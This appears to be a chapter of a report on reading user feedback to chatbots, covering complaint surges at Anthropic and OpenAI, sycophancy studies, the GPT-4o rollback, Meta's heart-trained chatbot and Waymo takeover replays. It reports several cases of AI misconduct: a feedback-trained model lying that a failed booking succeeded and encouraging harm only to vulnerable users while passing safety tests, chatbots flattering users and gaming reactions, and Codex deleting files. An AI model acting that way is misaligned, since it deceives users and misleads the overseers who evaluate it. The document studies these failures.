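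### Evidence that separates the readings

A reviewer who can see more than the act itself can often rule out some of its causes.

| Behaviour | Main readings | Evidence that would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Regenerating an answer | An error, a wish for variety, or a technical fault | Whether the request had one right answer; whether the first answer was slow or cut off; whether the user went back to it, edited the request or left |
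| Interrupting an agent | A mistake, a precaution, or a new requirement | The user's next message; what the agent was about to do; whether the user had to approve each action; whether they kept the work |
| Letting an agent run | Good work, or nobody watching | How quickly the user approved actions; whether they later undid the work; an independent check of the result |
| Leaving after an answer | Success, giving up, a long wait, or an outside interruption | Reading time and scrolling together; copying or exporting, including in later sessions; response time and usage limits; whether the user soon asked the same thing again |
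| Staying for a long conversation | Enjoyment, a large task, or a struggle | Whether the requests move forward or repeat; how often the user corrects the chatbot; whether the task gets finished |

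## Report buttons and surges of complaints

People who report an answer want the developer to know about it, unlike most people who regenerate an answer or leave a chat. Reporting takes more effort than a thumbs-down because the user has to find the form, choose a category and often describe the problem. That effort probably deters people who are only mildly annoyed, so reports should point to serious problems more often than thumbs-down votes do. It also deters some people who have seen a serious problem.

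### What report buttons are for

A thumbs-down is mostly useful when combined with thousands of others, but a single report can justify action, for example if a chatbot has sent sexual messages to a child. Companies therefore tend to send such reports to a safety or legal team. The categories on a report form usually describe harms, such as harassment or self-harm, more than ordinary mistakes.

Google's *AI-Generated Content* policy covers apps on Google Play, its Android app store, including those in which chatting with an AI is a central feature. It requires them to let users report or flag offensive content without leaving the app. Developers "should" also use the reports to improve their filtering and moderation, a weaker requirement than the "must" for the reporting feature. The policy doesn't prescribe a form or a response time. Because it concerns offensive content, an app could comply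 and still give users no way to report a factual error, such as the wrong opening hours for a pharmacy.

Article 16 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which store material that users supply, to let anyone report content they consider illegal. The service must then tell that person what it decided. This duty clearly applies to a public post, but less clearly to a private chatbot answer, which the company's own model wrote.

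Other report forms are for finding technical faults. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes the one OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, in October 2025. Users choose between "bug", "good result", "bad result" and "other", and can add details in their own words. Engineers can then trace the conversation through OpenAI's systems to the exact hardware that produced the answers, which the user wouldn't know.

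### Overlapping bugs in Claude

Many complaints together can show that a chatbot has changed, but a single bad answer rarely does, because every chatbot gives some bad answers every day. In early September 2025, Anthropic began investigating a decline in the quality of some of Claude's answers. Its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), describes two bugs.

The first bug affected a small percentage of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, with a greater impact from 29 August. The second affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. Three days after announcing these bugs, Anthropic added that the second had also affected the older Opus 3. The company was meanwhile investigating complaints about Opus 4.1, and it eventually identified three issues in total.

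The complaints must have been hard to sort. For ten days both bugs affected Sonnet 4, though most requests to it were probably unaffected. Two people using the same model could have run into different bugs, and a third could have been unhappy for an unrelated reason. The first bug was also already 24 days old when its impact grew, so an engineer who checked only what had changed in late August would have missed its origin. Anthropic said detailed user reports helped it identify and isolate the bugs.

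### A surge with no main cause

Complaints about Codex increased around 15 September 2025, when OpenAI released a new model for it. The Codex team had seen no sign of a problem in its own use or main product statistics, but assigned some of its best engineers to investigate full time. They reviewed more than 100 reported issues a day and found no single large fault.

The team did find several small problems. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, so the team removed it. Codex summarises long conversations and continues from the summary, and tests confirmed that its work got worse with each summary. More sessions were becoming long enough to be summarised. When Codex failed to edit a file, it sometimes deleted the file and wrote a new one, which could cause trouble if the user interrupted it between the two steps.

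Users also complained that tasks took longer, although OpenAI's measurements showed that response times had improved on average. In a few of the reported sessions, the model was retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits, so those users could well have been right about their own tasks.

Another bug made Codex switch languages in the middle of a sentence, and affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The total number of complaints could easily hide a bug that rare. Suppose an agent handles a million sessions a day and users normally complain about 1,000 of them. The bug affects 2,500 sessions, and 2% of those users complain about it, which adds 50 complaints, or 5%. Nobody would notice, because the daily total would vary by about 30 through chance alone, and by more on weekends or after a product launch. But if complaints about switched languages were counted separately and normally numbered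 two a day, a rise to 52 would be obvious.

Some of the decline may have come from how people used Codex. They were connecting it to more outside tools, and OpenAI's tests favoured simpler setups. If so, users could be right that Codex worked less well for them, even if OpenAI had broken nothing.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In March 2026, users of Claude Code began complaining that it seemed less intelligent, and later that it was forgetful and repeated itself. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traced the complaints to three changes.

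| Change | Dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to reduce long waits | 4 March to 7 April | Claude seemed less intelligent. |
| Deleting old reasoning when a user returned after more than an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug deleted it again at every later turn, so Claude forgot why it had done things. |
| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | The quality of its coding fell. |

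Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Anthropic started investigating in early March, when at most the first change was in place. At first it had trouble telling the reports from normal variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its employees' use reproduced the problems.

Anthropic made the first change after users complained that Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to freeze. The company's tests showed that less reasoning would make Claude slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks, and it judged this worthwhile. Many users disagreed. The earlier complaints had shown that some people disliked waiting, but not how much quality other users would give up for faster answers.

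The second change was a software error that took Anthropic more than a week to find. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a short test would miss it. An unrelated change to how the program displayed Claude's reasoning also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when employees tested the public version. A separate internal experiment made the bug even harder to reproduce.

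Weeks of testing before release had shown no harm from the instruction to write less. During the investigation, Anthropic used a wider set of tests and removed lines from Claude's instructions to see what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop for two models. That alone is fairly weak evidence, because running more tests makes it more likely that one will show a drop by chance. With 20 independent tests that each have a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. But removing one sentence takes little effort, so Anthropic was sensible not to wait for better evidence.

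Anthropic said that people who used its feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples had made the fixes possible. It also decided to have more of its employees use exactly the same version as the public. OpenAI had done the same with all its staff during the Codex investigation.

### How surges mislead

News coverage can increase complaints even when the chatbot's answers have not changed, because it prompts more people to report answers they dislike. People who have read that a chatbot has got worse may also blame it for errors they would previously have ignored.

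Coverage can also arrive late. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) described the anger over Claude in *Fortune* on 14 April. By Anthropic's dates, the company had already fixed the first two problems and hadn't yet caused the third. Some users who hadn't updated may still have had the bug, but a developer who used the headlines to date the fault would have looked in the wrong week.

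Much of the anger was about motive. Users and some competitors suggested that Anthropic was deliberately weakening Claude because it was short of computing power. The company denied this, and Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said it had reduced the default amount of reasoning because users thought Claude used too much of their allowance. The reduction did save computing power, so the suspicion wasn't absurd. But the users complaining couldn't know why Anthropic had made the change, so the number of complaints isn't evidence of its motive either way.

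A popular complaint may rest on one person's observations. Nolan reports that many people shared an analysis, apparently by Stella Laurenzo of the chipmaker AMD, which found that Claude had begun reading less of the surrounding code before editing files. Cherny replied that she was probably misreading some of the data, because Anthropic had hidden part of Claude's reasoning without reducing it. If he was right, everyone who repeated that part of the analysis also spread her mistake.

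Users sometimes treat such repetition as confirmation. In *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one person cited a Reddit discussion with "the exact same findings" to support their impression. The two discussions are independent evidence only if different people started them without reading each other's posts.

A single detailed complaint can be more useful than hundreds of identical ones. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, wrote that Claude Code had ignored instructions and repeated mistakes for two weeks even though he had set its effort to the maximum. The lower default effort therefore can't explain his trouble, but the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning could explain the repeated mistakes.

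Complaints may surge after a release because the new model has a bug or because users dislike its personality. In both cases, the complaints begin on the day of release and concern only the new version, so a reviewer has to read the chatbot's answers to tell which it is. The personality may itself be the failure, as with the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

### Deliberate false feedback

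Some people may report answers they know are sound, for example to stop a chatbot from criticising a politician they support. If the developer trains the chatbot on these reports, a small group could change the answers that everyone gets.

The standard way to find unreliable raters is to have several people judge the same answers. A statistical model starts with the majority verdict on each answer and estimates how often each person disagrees with it. It then recalculates the verdicts, giving less weight to people who seem less reliable, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. This works well against people who click at random, but it fails if dishonest raters form the majority, and it can penalise an expert who notices an error that everyone else missed.

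Most chatbot answers have only one reader, so the developer can't compare a report with other readers' judgments. The developer can instead ask other people to review a sample of the reported answers, or look for suspicious behaviour such as many identically worded reports within a few minutes.

Counting accounts instead of reports also helps. Suppose 200 people each report one answer about immigration, while 20 other accounts file 50 reports each. Those 20 are only 9% of the accounts but file 83% of the reports. Counting each account once limits their influence, unless the same people can easily open hundreds more.

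Abuse filters make mistakes too. When users complained that their Codex allowances were running out too fast, OpenAI traced some of the reports to its own abuse and fraud prevention systems, which had wrongly restricted certain accounts. If OpenAI had ignored feedback from restricted accounts, it would have discarded the reports that revealed the mistake.

Claude Code users had made the same complaint about their allowances in spring 2026, and Anthropic believes the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning was responsible. The same complaint can therefore have quite different causes at different companies.

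### Telling a fault from a wave of opinion

The first thing to establish is when the bad answers began, which may be well before people complained about them. Laurenzo's analysis placed the change in Claude Code between late February and early March, but the earliest change in Anthropic's account dates from 4 March. Part of what she saw may have had another cause, such as Anthropic's move in early February to start letting the model set how much it reasoned about each task. The hidden reasoning may also have misled her.

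The developer can then compare complaint rates across software versions and platforms. Counts alone don't show which version is at fault, since a new version used by 80% of people will receive about 80% of the complaints even if it is no worse than the others. A fault in one version should raise the complaint rate mainly there, while general publicity tends to raise it everywhere. Anthropic could narrow its search early because developers who connected their own software directly to Claude were unaffected, which suggested that the fault was in the programs built around the model. The Codex team tested software versions from 0.40 onwards and checked recent changes to the model's instructions, but neither explained the complaints.

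The last check is to reproduce the fault. In the forum thread about GPT-5.5, the user is asked to reproduce the problem in a new chat and send the session ID. The ID helps engineers find the records, but some of the faults described above would not appear in a new chat. The Claude Code bug appeared only after an hour's pause, and Codex got worse only after summarising a long conversation, so engineers need the original session to investigate faults like these.

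Engineers also have to run the same request many times, because a model's answers vary. If an update raised the failure rate on some task from 5% to 8%, they would need about 1,000 runs on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase with a conventional statistical test. A user who retries once and gets a good answer has therefore learned very little about whether the fault remains.

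## Why users approve of answers that fail them

Complaints, though noisy, come from unhappy users, so they miss the many failed answers that leave users content. Some of these answers please users more than a sound answer would have.

Users may approve of an answer that fails them because they cannot see the failure, as when a chatbot confidently gives the wrong closing time for a pharmacy. They may also see what the chatbot is doing and like it, as when it praises a weak business plan. This is *sycophancy*, which means telling users what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate or against their interests.

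More information would fix the problem when users approve of an answer because they don't know it is wrong, since nobody who finds the pharmacy closed will still be grateful for the answer. It may not help when users approve of an answer because it flatters them. A user who learns that the chatbot praises nearly every plan can still enjoy the praise and believe that this plan deserved it.

### Errors that users don't see

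Whether users approve of a faulty answer depends heavily on whether they notice the error. In the planning experiment by Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, people who noticed nothing wrong usually accepted the faulty answer, while most of those who saw the error did not. The gap is probably too large to explain by choosy people both noticing more and accepting less. Nahar and colleagues found that facts are especially hard to judge by eye.

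Approval is therefore weak evidence that an answer is true. In the worked example with 10 million answers, users had no complaint about 350,000 failures and 9.31 million sound answers. If all of those users gave a thumbs-up, 3.6% of the approved answers would be failures, not much below the 5% among all answers.

Real reactions seem to have the same weakness. Han and colleagues trained a model to predict which Meta AI answers would receive a heart, and it was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones. This may be partly because people tend to leave hearts in emotional conversations, which involve few facts.

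### Advice that takes the user's side

The best evidence on flattery comes from experiments on personal advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) begins by measuring how often 11 models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. The 11,587 prompts came from three sources: open questions asking for advice, posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and statements about harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. An LLM judge sorted the answers. Among those that took a clear position, the endorsement rate was the share that approved of the action.

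One Reddit user had hung rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. According to The Decoder, the top-voted human reply was that visitors should take their rubbish with them. GPT-4o's reply called the user's intention to clean up "commendable" and described the lack of bins as unfortunate.

The models endorsed 51% of the Reddit posters and 47% of the harmful statements. On the advice questions, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the paper reports that the models' rate was 48% higher. Its headline figure, that models affirm users 49% more often than humans do, appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, so it probably means percentage points and not a relative increase. The human rate for the Reddit posts was 0% by design, because the researchers picked posts that the forum had condemned.

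Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested how users react to replies that endorse their behaviour. In the first two, participants imagined being the poster in one of four disputes where Reddit users had sided against the poster. They read a reply that either endorsed the poster's behaviour or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved. The table shows how much the endorsing replies changed each average rating, on scales from 1 to 7.

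| Outcome | Imagined dispute, first study | Imagined dispute, second study | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of asking it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

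Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Endorsing replies, which people preferred, made them less likely to apologise or admit fault; 50% did so, compared with 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply.

The preference was modest. In the real-conflict study, the margin of error implies that ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random person from the endorsed group would give their chatbot a higher rating than a random person from the other group would about 59% of the time. Nobody could detect flattery from one rating, but a developer comparing two versions with thousands of users would clearly see higher ratings for the flattering one.

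Cheng and colleagues didn't test a neutral reply, because people often read neutral replies as mild endorsement. The gap in ratings could therefore come from pleasure at support or from annoyance at criticism. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) suggests that annoyance matters a lot. It compared an ordinary chatbot with an "objective" one and two flattering ones, in discussions that averaged 3.4 exchanges. The ordinary chatbot had the highest average satisfaction, at 4.41, and the objective one scored 3.76. Extra flattery didn't raise satisfaction, though the ordinary chatbot may already have been fairly agreeable.

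People who talked to the objective chatbot were also more likely to end up less confident in their opinion. The estimate is imprecise, with odds between 2 and 14 times as high as for the ordinary chatbot. If this result holds up, making a chatbot franker may lower users' approval even if making it more flattering would not have raised it.

No one heard the other side of the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right, and the chatbot that backed them may have given good advice. It is clearer who was wrong in the imagined disputes because outsiders had judged them, though those outsiders were Reddit users. All three experiments also measured ratings and intentions right after the conversation, not what people later did.

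The two mechanisms can overlap. Participants often called the endorsing chatbots "objective", "fair" or "honest", but they couldn't see that the chatbot would have agreed with them anyway. In the second study, participants rated the same reply 0.64 points lower in quality if they believed it came from an AI, but it influenced their judgement of the dispute just as much. Whether the style was warm or neutral made no clear difference to quality ratings or to people's sense of being right, so making replies less warm probably wouldn't help.

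### Thumbs-up for conversations that distort

Votes on a real product might not match ratings in an experiment. *Who's in Charge?* examined this for Claude, with far more data but much weaker controls. Its main analysis covered 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025. After a smaller model had removed purely technical chats, Claude Opus 4.5 graded each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. The rates below come from Anthropic's summary.

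| What the conversation could distort | Example | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms that a user's relatives are conspiring against them. | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Values | Claude declares a partner "toxic" and says that the user must leave. | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | Claude writes every message to a love interest, and the user sends them unchanged. | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

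About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind. Users usually asked for the answers they got, with questions such as "am I wrong?" and "what should I do?"

These grades are rough. More than 95% of them fell within one level of a human's grade, but the scale had only four levels, so a grader that called every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe cases.

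The votes come from the separate sample of rated Claude conversations described earlier, about 80% of which had a thumbs-up. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort got a thumbs-up more often than that. The paper shows the rate for each kind only on a chart, but none can be more than about 20 points above the 80% baseline.

The researchers then looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened. Approval fell well below the baseline when users appeared to have adopted distorted values or acted on advice that wasn't true to who they were, but it stayed above the baseline when they appeared to have adopted false beliefs.

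Much of this pattern comes from the definitions, so it doesn't establish that people change their minds once they have acted on bad advice. To count as a distorted action, a conversation had to show that the user regretted something they had done because of Claude, such as sending a message it had drafted. People who write "you made me do stupid things" tend not to give a thumbs-up, and someone who was happy with the message they sent wouldn't be in that group. The definition of false beliefs instead favors approving users, because the evidence that a user had adopted one included remarks close to praise, such as "you've opened my eyes".

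The result for values may also rest on very few conversations. The researchers detected no actual distortion of values in the December sample.

The finding about beliefs is still plausible because people with a false belief think it is true, whereas people who regret a message know that something went wrong. Most of the users who had adopted false beliefs expressed continued belief rather than regret, so waiting for them to complain won't reveal the problem.

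The sample is also subject to selection bias because users choose whether to vote, and people who rely heavily on Claude might approve of whatever it writes. The researchers analysed the whole conversation up to the rated message, so a user may have been approving of a useful recipe ten messages after the flattery. They don't know how the same users would have rated a franker answer. However, they found the same pattern in every subject area, so it is unlikely to exist only because personal topics attract more thumbs-up.

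An answer can also have the potential to distort without failing the user. In one invented conversation from the paper, a hungry, tired user with a report due asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". One answer tells the user to eat and then work for 45 minutes. Another gives much the same advice but leaves the decision to the user. The researchers count the first answer as the problem, but it did what the user asked, and a reviewer could reasonably prefer it.

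That example comes from a test of an Anthropic reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each of 360 invented conversations, and the reward model chose from increasingly large sets of them. The share of distorting answers among its choices barely changed as the sets grew. The reward model didn't show the preference for distorting answers that appeared in the raw votes, but it didn't correct for that preference either.

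### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the best-known case of user approval misleading a developer, OpenAI used votes both to train a model and to decide whether to release it. The company trains ChatGPT's models partly by reinforcement learning. A model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and changing how much each signal counts changes the model.

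The April update to GPT-4o combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of each user, and a new reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to check, and no test required for release measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results than to its testers' impressions and released the update.

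The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had convinced OpenAI that the model was behaving badly. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

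The A/B test was a poor check on the votes because it relied on the same kind of evidence. It compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which mostly reflect whether people like a model. If users approve of flattery in the feedback used for training, they will probably approve of it in testing too. The testers' judgement was more useful because it was a different kind of evidence.

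User feedback did help reveal the problem after the launch, perhaps because flattery that is pleasant in a single answer soon looks ridiculous when everyone's ideas receive it. OpenAI's account doesn't identify which signals were decisive. It also doesn't separate the effect of the votes from that of the other changes, so it's unclear how much the votes contributed to the problem.

OpenAI still considers votes useful because it believes a thumbs-down usually marks a real problem. Even if that's true, it doesn't make votes safe to train on. Suppose a developer compares two models on 1,000 answers each, and every displeased user votes.

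| Per 1,000 answers | Frank model | Flattering model |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that displease the user | 45 | 40 |
| Failures that don't | 15 | 110 |
| Sound answers that displease the user | 25 | 5 |
| **Thumbs-down votes** | **70** | **45** |
| Share of those votes that mark a failure | 64% | 89% |
| **All failures** | **60** | **150** |

For both models, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The flattering model fails two and a half times as often as the other, yet it gets fewer thumbs-downs, and a larger share of them are justified. The number of thumbs-downs can therefore be a misleading measure of a model even when each one is good evidence about the answer it is attached to.

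OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to holding back a model over testers' concerns, even when the A/B test looks good.

### Training Meta AI to earn hearts

Meta's experiment isolates the effect of approval better, because Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight their training gave to hearts. The researchers chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts better predicted return visits. When the share of a user's first-day answers with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher.

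The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. Training then rewarded answers for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million requests from real users.

| | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight | Strong weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | n/a | +9.7% | +28% |
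| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that the 28% rise amounted to 28 more per 100,000 answers, but every user got a chatbot that scored lower on helpfulness. The paper reports that drop as 16%, though a percentage means little on a scale with no natural zero. The introduction's claim of more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety" doesn't match these results.

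The chatbot's most visible way of getting hearts was to say goodbye. People often leave a heart at the end of a friendly chat, so the chatbot learned to end chats by saying things like "bye, sending love!" It sometimes did this when a user had just greeted it or typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions.

But the goodbyes can't account for most of the extra hearts. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. If that held in the experiment, raising the share of such messages by 2 percentage points would add only about 2% more hearts. The rest probably came from a more cheerful tone, which the researchers also observed. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

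The heart model sometimes gave valid refusals low scores because few people react warmly to them. Filtering unsafe examples out of its training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to offset the bias.

Meta's results also show how much the choice of feedback signal affects a chatbot's behavior, including in ways users didn't ask for. BlenderBot 3 became more provocative when Pang and colleagues selected for messages likely to get replies. Meta AI became more affectionate and quicker to end conversations when training rewarded heart reactions.

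### An early warning from simulated users

Six months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model might learn to do for a thumbs-up. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained a small Meta model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the reactions of users simulated by other language models. In each round, the model talked to these users, and the researchers converted the users' strongest reactions into thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes. They then trained the model to make the approved answers more likely before starting the next round.

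In one set of test conversations, the user asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users tended to react badly when the chatbot admitted the error. After training, it often lied that the booking had succeeded. At other times it tried to talk the user out of the trip, or carried on as though it had never tried to book.

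Other conversations tested the effect of rewarding flattery. Simulated users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence rewarded the chatbot for supporting them, and it learned to encourage them. It also learned to agree with political opinions, however extreme. The chatbot had already been through safety training and almost always behaved well at first, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

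The researchers then changed the mix of users so that only a minority rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background and give harmful encouragement only to them. A developer watching average approval would hardly notice, because if approval among that 2% rose from 50% to 100%, the overall figure would rise by only one percentage point.

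The remedies only partly worked. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's results on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using an LLM judge to remove bad conversations worked better, though it sometimes left subtler manipulation behind.

These experiments show what training can do with feedback of this kind, but they don't measure how common such feedback is. The researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. The vulnerable users were also easy to spot, because their descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Real people rarely describe themselves that way, though a long conversation or a stored memory may reveal the same traits. The booking result requires the fewest assumptions, because many real users can't see what a chatbot's tools are doing, and most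 would be pleased to hear that their flight is booked.

Developers can use votes without rewarding answers just because users approve of them. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations seeking personal guidance and 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back on Claude's answer and 9% when they didn't. An objection may therefore lead to a bad answer even when the previous one was sound.

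To test newer models, Anthropic had them continue real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. Users had shared these conversations by voting on them, up or down. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. The new training had used invented conversations, which another copy of Claude graded against written principles. Anthropic changed other things at the same time, so it can't say how much this training contributed. But the votes only supplied conversations for the test, so a thumbs-up from a flattered user couldn't count in favour of sycophancy.

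### When users are the best judges

A developer needs a good reason to overrule users who like an answer. Users know their own situation, while a reviewer who sees only the transcript may mistake kindness for flattery. Someone whose dog has just died may want only comfort, and a chatbot that provides it has served them well. *Who's in Charge?* acknowledges that its results might reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others, and such deference isn't obviously a mistake.

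Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* that most people given a choice of response styles preferred the sycophantic one. They chose it because it made them feel most understood, not because they thought its advice was better. So at least some users know what they are getting, and a developer would be wrong to read their sincere thumbs-up as praise for the advice.

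A user's approval is good evidence that an answer is good when the user can judge the result at the time of voting and is the main person it affects. The evidence gets weaker as either condition fails.

| Request | How much an immediate thumbs-up shows | What would test it later |
|---|---|---|
| A birthday poem | A lot, since the user's taste is the standard | Whether the user sent it |
| A spreadsheet formula | A lot if the user has run it, otherwise little | Whether the totals are right on new data |
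| A pharmacy's holiday hours | Very little | The pharmacy's own notice |
| Whether to apologise to a sister | Little, since she has no vote | How both of them feel a month later |
| Whether the neighbours are spying | Almost nothing, and it may point the wrong way | Independent facts, not the user's later opinion |

Even if users know their own interests, a chatbot's answers can also harm other people. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study became less willing to repair a relationship, which also hurts the other person in it, such as a sister, who never used the chatbot. User satisfaction can't measure that harm.

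Return visits come later than ratings but mostly measure the same thing. A person may return to a chatbot for the same reason they gave it a thumbs-up. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, endorsing replies raised both people's ratings and their stated intention to return. Meta picked hearts partly because they correlated with return visits, but rewarding hearts still made the chatbot less helpful.

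Asking users what happened after they received advice is better than relying on their approval of it. Anthropic proposes interviewing people after they have received guidance from Claude, which could show whether they took the advice and how it turned out. Such interviews would miss people who don't reply, and they wouldn't reveal false beliefs that people still hold. They would also need a comparison, because someone who took bad advice may never learn what better advice would have done.

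A randomized experiment would test whether users' initial approval is misleading. A developer could give some users a franker version of a chatbot and others a more agreeable one, then ask both groups six weeks later about the decision they got advice on. Suppose 85% of the agreeable group and 75% of the frank group approve at first. If 55% of the agreeable group and 65% of the frank group are still glad of the advice six weeks later, the first ratings were misleading. If the agreeable version is still ahead, and the people around its users are no worse off, critics of approval ratings are wrong about that kind of advice.

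The closest existing evidence supports the critics, though not decisively. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week experiment with a representative US sample. By the end, users of sycophantic AI were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions. *Who's in Charge?* also cites two randomised trials of sustained AI use from 2025, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues. Neither found a lasting benefit to well-being, even though participants in the second readily followed the AI's personal advice.

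## What sorting driver takeovers teaches, and where the comparison fails

Companies that develop automated cars face a similar problem. In a *takeover*, also known as a disengagement, a human driver takes control from an automated driving system. The company then knows that the driver wanted something different, but not whether the car was about to make a mistake.

A driver may take over because the car hasn't slowed for a cyclist. But drivers also take over when the car brakes too sharply for comfort, heads for the wrong exit, or can't do something they want, such as backing into a charging space. Some takeovers are accidental. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, drives the car while the owner watches the road. Its September 2026 release notes, published in Tessie's *2026.27.11 release notes & statistics*, describe a feature that can switch FSD back on when an inattentive driver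 may have turned it off unintentionally.

Cautious takeovers are the hardest to interpret. A driver who sees a child near the kerb can't safely wait to see whether the car will brake. Taking over is the right decision even if the car would have stopped, so the most careful drivers may produce the most false alarms.

### Waymo's replays

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, developed a way to estimate what would have happened without the takeover. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, applied it to 2019 tests around Phoenix, Arizona, with trained operators behind the wheel. In one example, the car starts slowing for a pedestrian on the pavement near a crossing. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over, and returns to the original speed.

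Waymo first simulated its own car. It gave the driving software the car's position, direction, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, along with the recorded sensor data, and let it drive the simulated car for a few seconds. In the example, the simulated car keeps slowing.

Next, Waymo checked whether the simulated car ever overlapped with another road user in the recording. Here it might, because the driver behind never had to brake in real life, so their recorded path could run through the back of the simulated car. That collision is unrealistic, since the driver would probably have slowed down too.

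When paths overlapped, Waymo therefore replaced the other person's recorded movements with movements simulated by a model of how people avoid collisions. In the model, the driver behind reacts to the slowing car after a delay, then brakes or swerves within human limits. If the vehicles still touched, Waymo counted a simulated contact and estimated its severity from the speed, the angle and what the car had hit.

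More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. The rest produced 29 simulated contacts in 6.1 million miles, which implies at least 29,000 takeovers, or an average of at least one every 210 miles. Waymo also recorded 18 real contacts, one of them during a further 65,000 miles without an operator. Schwall and colleagues say that only a "tiny fraction" of takeovers were for safety reasons.

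If contact were the only kind of failure, takeovers would have a precision below 0.1%. The replays were still worthwhile, because a company that counted only real crashes would have missed most of its worst cases. In eight of the 47 contacts, an airbag went off or would have done, and five of those eight were simulated.

It would also have had a misleading picture of what goes wrong. In 14 of the 18 real contacts, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, which an operator can do little to prevent. Only two of the 29 simulated contacts were rear-end collisions, while 14 were angled collisions, such as another car turning across the Waymo car's path. The operators had presumably prevented many angled collisions, so these rarely appeared in the crash record.

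The simulations modeled only one response by other road users to each situation, but real people's reaction times vary, and a slightly slower driver could turn a near miss into a crash. With so many takeovers, even a small error rate matters. If the simulations missed a contact in one of every thousand takeovers, they would miss about 29 contacts, as many as they found. The true error rate may be far smaller, since most takeovers were probably nowhere near a collision. Schwall and colleagues call the simulations "informative, but not definitive".

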